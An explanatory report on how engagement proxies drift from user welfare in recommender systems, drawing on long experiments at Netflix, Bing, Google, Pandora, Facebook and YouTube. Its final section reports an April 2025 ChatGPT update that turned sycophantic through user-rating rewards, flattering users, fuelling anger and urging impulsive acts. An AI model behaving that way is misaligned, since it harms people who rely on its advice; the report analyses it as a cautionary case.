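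The best-known case involves a heart drug. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, recount that patients with certain irregular heartbeats were more likely to die of heart problems. The drug reduced the irregular heartbeats and regulators approved it, but later trials found that it significantly increased deaths from heart problems.

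The paradox can arise in three situations, all of which have plausible equivalents in recommenders.

A treatment such as autoplay may also harm the outcome through a separate route. Suppose that ten extra minutes of viewing normally raise the chance that someone returns next month by 1 percentage point. Autoplay adds ten minutes but irritates people enough to lower that chance by 3 points, for a net loss of 2 points. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, an article on survival in medical trials, distinguishes between two kinds of separate harm. Larger improvements in the surrogate can still predict better outcomes if the harm is unrelated to the size of the improvement, but they may bring no benefit if the harm grows in proportion to it.

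Alternatively, a third factor may cause both the surrogate and the outcome, as in the causal form of Goodhart's law. For example, people with more free time may click more and return more often.

The third possibility is that a change to the system improves the metric for one group of users, while the metric matters to the goal only for another. Suppose casual users are more likely to return if they click more, while keen users return anyway. If the two groups are the same size, a change that brings three more clicks from each keen user and one fewer from each casual user raises average clicks. But fewer people return, because the casual users are clicking less.

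*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes VanderWeele's suggestion to ask whether each of these three situations might apply before relying on a surrogate. If the answer is "probably not" for all three, the surrogate deserves more confidence, although this is still a matter of judgement.

A strong correlation doesn't rule out the paradox. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues explain that the risk also depends on the size of the effects. A weak surrogate may be safe for judging a treatment with large benefits, but a treatment with tiny effects can turn out harmful even when the surrogate is very good. Many revisions to a mature recommender have tiny effects. If their effects on the surrogate and the goal follow bell curves centred on zero, with a correlation of 0.9, about one revision in seven moves the two in opposite directions.

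Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop considered such reversals rare, but they were mostly comparing short-run and long-run versions of company metrics. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) offers a way to estimate the risk of a reversal when a new study measures only the surrogate. Researchers start from an earlier study that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, then calculate how likely harm would be if the relationship between them had changed by different amounts. The paper applies the method to two HIV trials. A recommender company could do the same for retention if it had a suitable long experiment, but for well-being it would first have to run a study large enough to measure it.

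## What do experiments that ran for months or years show?

A company can check whether an early test result is misleading by keeping the test running. Engineers then have to maintain two versions, and some users go without a change that the company believes is better. Even so, at least seven platforms have tested a single feature for three months or longer, according to Sigerson and colleagues. These tests can show whether an effect grows, shrinks, stays the same or reverses sign, with a short-run gain becoming a long-run loss or the opposite.

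### Tests in which the early result held

Netflix's study *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,098 new versions of the company's personalisation algorithms. It used each member's first 14 days of data to predict their average daily result over 63 days, then checked whether the prediction led to the same decision as waiting the full 63 days. The decisions matched in about 95% of cases. The predictions would never have led to launching a version that turned out to be significantly harmful on the same metric.

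The 95% agreement overstates how well the early decision identifies good versions, because most versions have no clear effect and fail at both 14 and 63 days. If Netflix launched only versions with a significant gain, 79% of those it chose at 14 days would also have passed at 63 days, and it would have found 65% of the versions that passed at 63 days. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 versions pass at 63 days. Netflix would then launch 82 versions at 14 days, 17 of them wrongly, and miss 35 others that pass at 63 days. The two decisions would differ on 52 versions and agree on about 95%, compared with 90% agreement for a rule that never launched anything.

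The two results also overlap, since the 63-day average includes the first 14 days. If a version raised viewing by 1% for two weeks and then lowered it by 0.2% for the next seven weeks, the 63-day average would still show a small gain.

Zhang and colleagues studied whether Netflix could test faster. They calculate that the company would need about 53% more tests to achieve the same gains if it shortened each test to two weeks, but the shorter cycle could allow up to four times as many. The calculation assumes that the extra ideas would be as good as the current ones and that their gains would add up. Both assumptions are doubtful for a mature recommender whose easy improvements have already been made.

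Microsoft found similar stability. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) considered how effects change as users get used to a new design, looking at novelty effects and at primacy effects, in which people struggle with, say, a new menu before they come to prefer it. The researchers found no experiment in which either effect turned a significant result into a significant result in the opposite direction. Significant effects more often grew in their original direction.

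They also found that many apparent trends were noise. In one test of two identical versions, the measured effect began below zero and rose for four days, a pattern that could be mistaken for users getting used to a change.

This kind of search could easily miss a small reversal, because the effect has to be statistically significant twice. Suppose a revision slightly raises a metric at first and slightly lowers it later, and the test has a 10% chance of detecting each effect. Only about 1% of such reversals would be significant in both directions. Running the test for longer doesn't always help. For sessions per user, a key Bing measure of whether people return, the margin of error hardly shrank over a month. Kohavi and colleagues also advise against extending tests that are significantly negative after a couple of weeks, so a team that follows this advice will rarely see an early loss turn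 into a gain.

Some of the longest tests compare ranked feeds with mostly chronological ones. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms have kept some users on chronological feeds for months or years, and that these users spend substantially less time on the service and are less likely to keep using it. In one Facebook test, time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. In tests in 2020, time spent over three months averaged 20% lower on Facebook and 10% lower on Instagram. Twitter put a group of users on a chronological feed in 2016, and a 2022 paper reported that they saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

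Ranking feeds largely by predicted engagement therefore seems to raise activity in both the short and long run. However, the ranked feeds in these tests also used quality signals and many other adjustments, so the results don't show what ranking by engagement alone would do. The tests also compare two very different kinds of feed, whereas drift happens through many small changes to a ranked feed.

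Sometimes an effect changes a lot in size but not in direction. Sigerson and colleagues cite a Pinterest test of notification badges that lasted more than a year. The badges raised the number of daily users by 7% soon after the test began, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. Launching the badges based on the early result would have been right, even though that result was nearly three times the later gain.

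### Tests in which the effect changed direction

The best-known cases of disagreement involve the quality of what people see.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality signals | Posts seen up about 0.4% after one month | Activity lower after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the holdout's after three months |
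| Facebook sent fewer notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent higher after one year |
| Bing showed less relevant results | People worked harder to refine their searches | People came back less often |

The first Facebook test is the most relevant to drift because it shows what can happen when a feed relies more on engagement. The company randomly selected some users and ranked their feeds with fewer quality signals. The signals that mattered most targeted clickbait and "ads farms", sites that exist mainly to show ads. After a month without them, these users were more active by most measures. If Facebook had based its decision on that month, it could have removed the signals for everyone and reported a gain.

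The effects of YouTube's demotion of trashy videos and Facebook's cut in notifications went the other way, from negative to positive. A launch rule based on the first few weeks would have rejected both changes. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a post by Meta's data scientists, explains that they kept the notification test going because they suspected that more satisfied users would eventually use Facebook more. Usage rose gradually, and by the end of the year it was higher among people who received fewer notifications.

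The Bing result differs slightly because two metrics moved in opposite directions. When the company deliberately worsened some users' results, those users put more effort into the same tasks but gradually lost confidence in the search engine. The Bing bug that raised queries per user by over 10% also raised revenue per user by over 30%, because people clicked on more ads. Kohavi and colleagues could therefore report that individual metrics hardly ever reversed direction, and also that Bing's short-run metrics could conflict sharply with its long-term goals.

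The evidence for the Facebook and YouTube results is weaker than for the Netflix comparison. Cunningham and colleagues take Facebook's two-year result from a book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, and YouTube's from an employee quoted in a book by John Doerr. They give no figure for either later effect. Facebook presumably also revised its feed many times in two years, so the early gain and the eventual loss may not have come from exactly the same difference.

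Participants in the workshop run by Sigerson and colleagues said that reversals are also more common when games charge players too aggressively, and in some pricing tests. Airbnb has found reversals caused by the time between a booking and the stay. If a new rule lowers the price of nights three months away, hosts sell more of those nights in the first few weeks, while nights in the current month sell as usual. Three months later, hosts have already sold many dates that could have sold at a higher price.

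### Effects that keep growing

A reversal can occur when a change has a quick effect and a slower one that works against it. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015), a Google paper, shows how to measure the slower effect separately. People who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads ("ads blindness"), while people who see useful ones become more willing to click ("sightedness").

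This learning is hard to detect in an ordinary A/B test, because clicks also depend on which ads each group sees that day. Google therefore gives one group the new version, often for about three months, and then shows both groups the same version again. If the groups still click at different rates, their earlier experience must have caused the difference.

To track the learning as it happens, Google also shows the new version each day to a fresh random sample of people who, unlike the long-term group, are used to the old version. Across ten changes to the number or ranking of ads, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly.

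Suppose adding more ads raises total ad clicks by 6% on the first day, but people gradually become 8% less likely to click, with half of that decline in the first three weeks. After two weeks, clicks are still about 2.9% higher than before. They return to their original level after about five weeks and end up 2.5% lower.

Hohnhold and colleagues warn that short tests can wrongly suggest that more ads always bring more money. They report that Google cut the number of ads on its mobile pages by about half over two years, which benefited both users and the business. In 2011, Google had also changed its ad auction to put more weight on whether people were satisfied after clicking.

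The music service Pandora tracked a similar effect for much longer, in an experiment with almost 35 million listeners that ran for 21 months, from June 2014 to April 2016 (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*). Each of nine groups received a different combination of three, four or six ad breaks an hour and an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break. The lightest schedule allowed three ads an hour and the heaviest allowed twelve. In practice, these two groups heard about 2.7 and 5.0 ads an hour, partly because Pandora hadn't sold every slot and had changed the schedule only in its mobile app.

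A 10% increase in ads reduced listening time by about 0.2% early in the experiment and by 0.7% at the end. The effect grew for 12 to 15 months before it levelled off, so a test lasting a month or two could have understated it by a factor of three. In a second Pandora experiment, with over seven million users, listening also took more than a year to stabilise. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports that paid subscriptions settled in less than six months.

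Most of the decline in listening came from people returning to Pandora less often. Active listeners using it on fewer days accounted for 42% of the decline, and people who didn't listen at all in the final month accounted for 40%. The remaining 18% or so came from shorter listening on the days when people used Pandora, and a short test is best at measuring this kind of change within a visit.

Pandora couldn't have learned this reliably from its ordinary records. Goli and colleagues also tried several standard methods of estimating the effects from past behaviour, and the results were often biased. By some estimates, more ads would reduce paid subscriptions, but in the experiment subscriptions rose, presumably because people paid to avoid the ads.

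Although the harm tripled, running more ads may still have made business sense. With 10% more ads an hour and 0.7% less listening, people would still hear about 9% more ads in total. Ads also don't always drive people away. Goli and colleagues cite an experiment in which more prominent ads increased use of a search engine, perhaps because the ads were informative.

Slow effects can hide much of the damage from a series of revisions. Suppose a company launches one revision a month, and each eventually reduces listening by 0.5%. A third of that loss appears immediately, and the rest builds up evenly over the following year. Just after the twelfth launch, listening is down by about 3.8%. Even if the company launches nothing more, listening will fall by another 2.2%.

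Sigerson and colleagues cite a YouTube test that ran for more than four months and made home-page recommendations more varied. More people watched at least one video a day, and this benefit grew over time.

### What happens after the change ends

Some effects disappear soon after a company withdraws a change. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) describes a test in which Spotify gave some listeners personalised podcast recommendations. The effects were large during the test but shrank quickly once it ended, and some vanished. This suggests the recommendations hadn't created lasting habits or permanently changed what Spotify's algorithms offered those listeners. But Spotify promoted podcasts to all its users soon afterwards, which might also have narrowed the difference between the groups.

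Other effects last longer. After a 47-day test at Bing, the two groups still differed in sessions per user for about three weeks. In another case, a bug gave people a very bad experience, and their behaviour still hadn't fully recovered after three months. The week-long sleep campaign that Luo and colleagues studied kept raising engagement for several weeks after it ended.

These differences affect how long it takes to repair drift. If a harmful revision does harm only while it is in place, removing it should restore most of what people lost, and do so within weeks. If people have learned to distrust the recommendations, the company may have to wait months for them to return, and its short tests will understate the benefit of the repair.

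### How common are sign reversals?

Nobody has published a systematic count of how often results reverse over time. Sigerson and colleagues held a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, and most didn't consider reversals a common concern. The participants agreed that published work probably exaggerates the problem, because a surprising reversal is more interesting than a result that stays the same. Their judgement is valuable because their experience includes many unpublished tests, although outsiders can't check it.

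If Netflix's early decisions would have launched about 8% of the versions, as in the earlier example, there would have been about 90 launches. With no significantly harmful result among 90 independent launches, the true rate of harmful launches would probably be below 3%. That limit is less certain in practice because versions in the same test share a comparison group, and it applies only to losses that Netflix could detect in the 63-day average.

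A 3% reversal rate would be unlikely to cancel the gains from other launches, because each reversal would need to do about 32 times as much harm as an ordinary launch did good. If 30% of a team's launches reversed, each would need to do only 2.3 times as much harm. The company-wide average could therefore be reassuring even if a team that works on content quality, aggressive charging or prices has a serious problem. Quality is also what people most often fear will get worse in engagement-based feeds.

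The published long tests may not be representative, because companies don't choose them at random. Sigerson and colleagues explain that teams usually end tests with very large effects early, and keep long holdouts mainly for their most important changes. Teams are especially quick to stop a test that looks bad. This leaves more evidence about whether early gains last than about whether early losses would have become gains. Companies could be unknowingly rejecting many changes like YouTube's demotion of trashy videos.

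The Netflix comparison also lasted only two months, while Pandora's listeners took a year or more to adjust. A recommender that slowly bored its users could have looked successful throughout the comparison.

Probably at most a few in a hundred ordinary ranking changes judged by a company metric therefore show a detectable reversal within two months. The rate is higher for changes to content quality, but the exact figure is unknown. Too few public tests have lasted more than a year to estimate a rate over that period.

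However, drift can happen without reversals. A revision can raise watch time in both the first week and the second year while making people less glad that they watched. Five hundred such revisions would pass every long-run check on watch time. Sigerson and colleagues explicitly leave out methods for measuring the combined effect of many revisions, so their view that reversals are rare applies to individual revisions.

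### What the long tests measured

Almost all these experiments measured activity, retention or revenue, which are closer to the company's goal than to the user's. A few also surveyed users. In the Facebook notification test, people who received fewer notifications were both more satisfied and more active. When Facebook compared its 2018 "meaningful social interaction" ranking with a holdout, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction was 0.5% higher under the new ranking.

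Researchers can also use an existing holdout to study the benefit to users directly. Collis's *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* used one from a nine-year Facebook experiment to examine how ads affect users' welfare. The experiment's length is useful because people may be slow to adjust their behaviour.

Without such a direct measure, even a long test can miss harm to people who stay. By the end of the Pandora experiment, the group with the most ads had only 2% fewer weekly listeners than the control group, although its members had heard about 38% more ads an hour. Someone who found the extra ads irritating but kept listening for just as long would not have reduced Pandora's listening figures.

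## What has happened in products revised for years?

A product's history comes closer to showing drift than a long experiment that isolates the effect of one change, because it covers many changes at once and how publishers, politicians and video makers reacted to them. But this also makes causes harder to separate. Facebook's feed and YouTube's recommendations have some of the fullest public records, because a former Facebook employee leaked a large collection of internal documents and YouTube's engineers have explained many of their decisions.

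### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook began to predict which posts someone might want to interact with friends about and show them higher in the feed (Mosseri, 2018, *Bringing People Closer Together*). The company said it would also favour posts from friends and family over posts from publishers, and keep demoting posts that goad people into commenting.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented this as a sacrifice for users' well-being. He cited research suggesting that interacting with friends was better for people than passively watching videos, and he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article about the leaked documents, describes a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and employees feared that people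 might eventually stop using Facebook altogether.

The company measured the change's success with a points system:

| Response to a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare, or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

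Under this scheme, an insulting comment could earn a post as many points as a comforting one. At 1 point per like and 30 per significant comment, a photo of a new baby with 200 likes and 5 significant comments would score 350. A post attacking a politician would score 1,220 with only 20 likes but 40 significant comments.

Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in autumn 2018 that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. A BuzzFeed list of things that white people say had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant, the comments carried as much weight as 480,000 likes before the multipliers. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of that year, so he wasn't a neutral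 observer, but Facebook's own data scientists cited his complaint in a memo about the ranking's "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

Facebook's tests in August 2018 suggested that the change was working for the company. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly than before and the number of daily users mostly improved. In a November 2019 note cited by KEYT, Facebook researchers also said the new metric had quickly helped engagement. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys by data scientists in the summer of 2018, many users felt that their feeds had got worse.

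The holdout comparison described earlier was slightly more favourable, but top satisfaction ratings rose by only 0.5%. If 2,000 of every 10,000 people in the holdout gave the top rating, about 2,010 would have done so with the new ranking. Cunningham and colleagues report that effects on other survey measures, such as whether the feed showed people important to the user, were barely significant or not significant.

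The summer surveys and the holdout can both be right, because repeated surveys also reflect bad publicity and changes in what publishers and politicians post. Those effects largely cancel out in a holdout comparison.

Some evidence suggests that the ranking did change what people posted. In April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote that a Polish party's social media team estimated the share of its posts that were negative had risen from 50% to 80% because of the new ranking. Spanish parties told the researchers they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

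The parties had an interest in blaming Facebook for their own behaviour, so the estimates may be exaggerated. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% increase in insults and threats on Spanish Facebook pages about social and political debate. But that increase occurred over the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, a period that began before the ranking change. The clashes also gave people other reasons to be angry.

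### When the proxy decided which repairs to keep

Facebook's data scientists soon began proposing fixes. They came to focus mainly on "downstream MSI" (MSI stands for meaningful social interactions), the part of the algorithm that raised a post in someone's feed if people further along the chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it.

Suppose a user has a 1% chance of commenting on a post and a 2% chance of resharing it. If she reshares it, 300 people will see it and 1% of them will comment. The expected number of comments is 0.01 from her and 0.02 × 300 × 0.01 = 0.06 from the people who see her reshare. The post could therefore rank high in her feed mainly because other people might comment on it, even if it doesn't interest her much.

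Early tests showed that reducing this factor for civic and health posts limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed to Zuckerberg that the company extend the change to other subjects. She wrote afterwards that he was open to testing it, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

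Facebook had introduced MSI partly as a proxy for well-being. According to Stepanov, by 2020 the company would launch a revision meant to make the feed healthier only if it left MSI largely intact. A launch rule like this can bias losses in one direction, as in the earlier model of launches. But one memo isn't enough to establish how often Facebook applied the rule.

The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* reports that, starting in 2017, Facebook's algorithm gave emoji reactions such as "love" and "angry" five times the weight of a like. According to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of the article, an employee had warned that this might favour controversial posts. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

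The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" did far more to promote posts. This fairly corrects the idea that Facebook's formula mainly rewarded anger. If people used "love" 27 times as often, "angry" supplied less than 4% of the points from those two reactions. But "angry" could still have supplied most of the points for a particular post that many people hated.

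Facebook eventually cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity was unaffected. The effect on activity may have been too small to detect. Even so, the result suggests that Facebook could still make some improvements in quality with little or no loss of engagement, so some of the harm seems to have brought the company little or no benefit.

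Lowering the scores of individual posts was a less reliable fix. When Facebook's algorithms classified a post as bad, the company could halve its score, but a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to put a post at the top of a feed.

### How far to trust the leaked documents

Facebook disputes this picture. A spokesman told the Journal that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* quotes a company statement that meaningful engagement with friends and family is better for well-being than the alternative. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, accused the newspaper of cherry-picking quotes from leaked material. He argued that the company can reject a researcher's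 idea without ignoring the research, because a proposed fix may do more harm than good.

He has a point about selection, because a whistleblower and then journalists decided which documents the public would read about. Employees whose job is to find problems also write more memos about problems than about posts that made people feel better. The documents are therefore better evidence that particular harms occurred than of how common those harms were.

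Facebook could answer that question by publishing its full results. In 2021, Stray and colleagues noted that nothing had yet been published about the outcomes of the 2018 change. Even the evidence in Facebook's favour, including the holdout's results on satisfaction and well-being, comes largely from an archive of leaked internal documents.

### Taking comments and shares out of political ranking

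In 2021, Facebook began to reduce the role of engagement in ranking political posts, which make up about 3% of what Americans see in their feeds. Stepanov and Gupta (2021) announced the first tests in *Political Content in Feeds*, a post that the company updated for four years. SiliconANGLE (2025) and Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content* describe how the company later relaxed the restrictions.

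| Date | Treatment of political posts |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | Facebook tests showing fewer of them to a small share of users |
| August 2021 | Expanded tests put less weight on predicted comments and shares, and more on predicted negative feedback |
| July 2022 | Facebook applies the lower weights on comments and shares worldwide |
| April 2023 | It continues moving from engagement towards survey-based signals |
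| January 2025 | Meta plans to show more political posts from accounts that people follow, using signals such as likes and views |
| September 2025 | Meta's policy is to treat political posts more like other content |

The August 2021 announcement understated the change. Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale* quotes later reporting by the Journal that Facebook removed all the weight on predicted comments and shares for civic posts. Affected users told Facebook they saw less content they didn't find valuable. Use of the service fell somewhat, which the company apparently accepted. This suggests its launch rule had changed since Stepanov's meeting with Zuckerberg.

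In late 2021, Zuckerberg and the board went further and told the company to demote posts on "sensitive" subjects as much as possible. Viewership then fell more for publishers that Facebook rated as high quality than for publishers that users trusted less. Complaints about misinformation rose, and donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell in the first half of 2022. The Washington Times (2023) reports that an internal analysis described the cost as "high and inefficient", and that the company had chosen a more gradual approach by the summer of 2022.

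Reducing political content was a poor proxy too. Most users wanted at least as much civic content as they were getting, according to an internal presentation. Divisiveness and misinformation bothered them instead. The share of American users who thought Facebook was bad for politics stayed around 60% throughout, perhaps because few of them knew anything had changed.

Meta's 2025 policy shows that a company can also reverse a fix. Meta says it uses "direct and indirect signals" to rank political posts but doesn't list their weights, so outsiders can't tell from the policy whether predicted comments and shares count again.

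### YouTube changes its metric

YouTube used to recommend videos mainly based on clicks. To explain why this was a problem, YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. She clicks on a video that seems to show the match, finds someone talking about it in a bedroom, and tries another. If she watches five such videos for ten seconds each before finding the real footage and watching it for 20 minutes, the misleading videos get five of her six clicks but only 4% of her viewing time.

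YouTube began changing its recommendations in March 2012. Its *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compares clicks to channel surfing, in which a person flips through 20 programmes but might recommend only those she watched to the end. YouTube also changed its search later that year, and summed up the experimental results as "less clicking, more watching".

Views fell by 20% immediately, but YouTube reported that total viewing time rose at once and kept rising with further adjustments. If both figures cover the whole site, the average view must have become at least 25% longer. A launch rule against large falls in views would have blocked the change. Cunningham and colleagues cite YouTube's later claim that retention increased in the long term.

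Some creators had already started making their videos shorter so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, while others were making them longer to collect more minutes. YouTube warned both groups that this might not work, because the company was trying to increase the length of the whole viewing session rather than the time spent on one video.

YouTube treated longer viewing as a sign that people were happier, which is reasonable for the tennis fan but not for someone who stays up later than she meant to. Fortune (2019) reports that critics inside and outside the company blamed watch time for rewarding outlandish and offensive videos. YouTube used its corporate metrics, including watch time, to guide decisions about staff pay as well as its recommendation software.

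YouTube tried to fix some of these problems without changing the main metric. In 2015, it noticed sensational tabloid-style videos on people's home pages and began to demote them. This is probably the change that lowered watch time by 0.5% after three weeks in the earlier comparison of short and long tests. YouTube has since reported that, over two and a half months, watch time rose to 0.5% above what it would have been without the demotion.

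YouTube added surveys a few years after it switched to watch time. Arab News quotes Jim McFadden, a YouTube engineer who realised that "there's nothing really in our data about how much I like this". YouTube began asking nearly 10% of its users about videos they had watched. One version offered five answers, from "one of the best" to "one of the worst". Engineers used the answers to predict which videos other people would find satisfying, and they put less emphasis on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which people use for different reasons.

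YouTube now measures "valued watchtime," which counts only time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars. Two people who each watch for an hour have the same watch time, but one might have 50 minutes of valued watchtime and the other only 20. Because most people never answer a survey, a model predicts the missing ratings. The company keeps some real answers out of the training data to check the model's accuracy.

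YouTube used the surveys alongside its older metrics. When it first added survey results to its recommendations, its main goal was still to maximise viewing time. In 2019, according to Fortune, it hadn't yet settled how a new metric called "quality watch time" would work. In 2025, Search Engine Journal quoted a YouTube manager on the use of satisfaction surveys and noted that clicks and watch time remained important.

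Surveys also can't protect goals that users don't share. Someone might sincerely rate a video claiming the moon landing was faked as one of the best of the week. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at YouTube, acknowledged that people report satisfaction with "quite a variety of things". YouTube therefore trains separate models on human evaluators' judgements to identify "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. After it began demoting these videos in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching those it recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. YouTube reported this figure itself, and it measures exposure rather than what people came to believe.

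YouTube's history shows that a company can notice a bad proxy and accept an immediate loss on the old metric to adopt a better one, but not how much harm the old proxy had done. The public accounts of Facebook and YouTube don't compare today's users with a group who kept the original recommender, so growth or decline could have come from phones, competitors or new kinds of content. Twitter's chronological group, which dates from 2016, is closer to such a group, but even its members read posts by people who were writing for an audience with ranked feeds.

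### Do people engage more with worse content?

Facebook and YouTube have made conflicting claims about whether borderline content is more engaging. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. YouTube says it hasn't seen evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average, and points out that flat-Earth videos get far fewer views than other videos. Views are weak evidence, because they depend partly on YouTube's recommendations, and YouTube deliberately recommends borderline videos less.

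Many of the platform employees in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had found negative correlations between engagement and quality, which they considered large enough to cause important problems. The correlations didn't occur everywhere, and were stronger for political and health content and for posts that had passed through long chains of reshares.

In 2019, Facebook found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality on its own scoring system. In 2020, it compared posts' reach with survey answers and found that posts with very high reach, especially the top 1% or 2%, were rated "good for the world" less often than average and "bad for the world" more often. Between 60% and 80% of the most-viewed posts and links that Facebook listed in 2021 and 2022 failed basic quality checks, such as whether the content was original. Each list had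 only 20 items, so the lists are much better evidence about extremely popular content than about an ordinary feed.

Outside researchers have mostly studied language. Brady and Van Bavel's 2021 meta-analysis found that each extra moral-emotional word in a tweet was associated with a 12% higher chance of sharing. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) found that people shared posts about their political opponents roughly twice as often as posts about their own side. These results suggest that a ranking based on predicted shares will favour hostility if nothing else in the formula counts against it. They don't prove that the posts were bad, since people have good reasons to express moral outrage at some events.

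Two studies seem to contradict this. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a chronological feed in 2020, views of untrustworthy content rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. On Twitter, people with a chronological feed saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" posts. These results don't show that ranking by engagement improves quality, because the ranked feeds also used quality signals, which can hide a negative relationship between engagement and quality.

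Suppose a service has 100 posts, divided as follows:

| | High quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|
| High engagement | 10 posts | 40 posts |
| Low engagement | 40 posts | 10 posts |

The service shows a post if it is high in either engagement or quality, so it drops only the 10 posts that are low in both. High-quality posts make up 50 of the remaining 90, or 56%, compared with 50% in a chronological feed that shows everything. The ranked feed looks better even though only a fifth of the high-engagement posts are high-quality.

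Looking only at the posts that users saw can mislead in the other direction. Suppose engagement and quality are unrelated, with 25 posts in each cell of the table, and the service again drops the posts that are low in both. Half of the engaging posts it shows are high quality, compared with all of the unengaging ones, because it shows unengaging posts only if they are high quality. An analyst would find a strong negative relationship between engagement and quality that doesn't exist among all posts.

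To avoid both errors, a company could have people rate a random sample of all available posts, including those the ranking would have left out. Cunningham and colleagues report that workshop participants knew of the problem but still felt the evidence often supported a negative relationship. Outsiders rarely have access to the posts a platform chose not to show.

Smitha Milli, one of the paper's co-authors, and her colleagues showed Twitter users tweets from the users' own ranked timelines and asked, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets of that type. This meant the researchers didn't need a general definition of quality. The answers were 0.18 standard deviations lower for political tweets than for other tweets. If the answers for both types follow equally wide bell curves, the average political tweet was rated higher than only about 43% of other tweets.

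This doesn't prove that the ranking caused the difference, because people might dislike political tweets in any order. The Shorenstein Center's *Social media is designed to create strong emotions* reports that computer scientists at Cornell and UC Berkeley also found that Twitter's algorithm amplified tweets expressing strong emotions, especially anger. Together, the results fit the idea that the ranking promoted political anger to people who hadn't asked for it. But people give only a quick opinion when asked about a tweet, and they might later be glad they read news they would rather have avoided.

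### A ChatGPT update that pleased users too much

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Someone deciding whether to quit her job would get poor advice from such an assistant, even if she enjoyed the conversation.

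The company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each update, engineers often tested many small adjustments separately, then combined them into one model and evaluated the result. They trained the model by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals, and making highly scored answers more likely. Each signal has a weight, as in a feed's ranking formula.

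The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average of these scores. Two separate adjustments each shift 20% of the weight from the main signal to the ratings.

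| Weight on users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (before either adjustment) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% (either adjustment alone) | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% (both adjustments) | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training still favours the honest answer after either adjustment alone, but starts to favour flattery when engineers combine them. Testing each change separately would never reveal this, although testing the combined model could, if the test measured flattery.

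OpenAI's offline evaluations of the combined model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But the metrics in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to the training. If people rate flattery highly, training on their ratings will make the model more flattering, and similar ratings in the test will then make it look successful. YouTube had put less emphasis on thumbs ratings years earlier because they were an unreliable sign of enjoyment.

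Some expert testers who talked to the model before launch said its behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its launch process had no test for sycophancy. It went with the positive results from evaluations and users over the testers' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call", and has since promised to change its launch rules.

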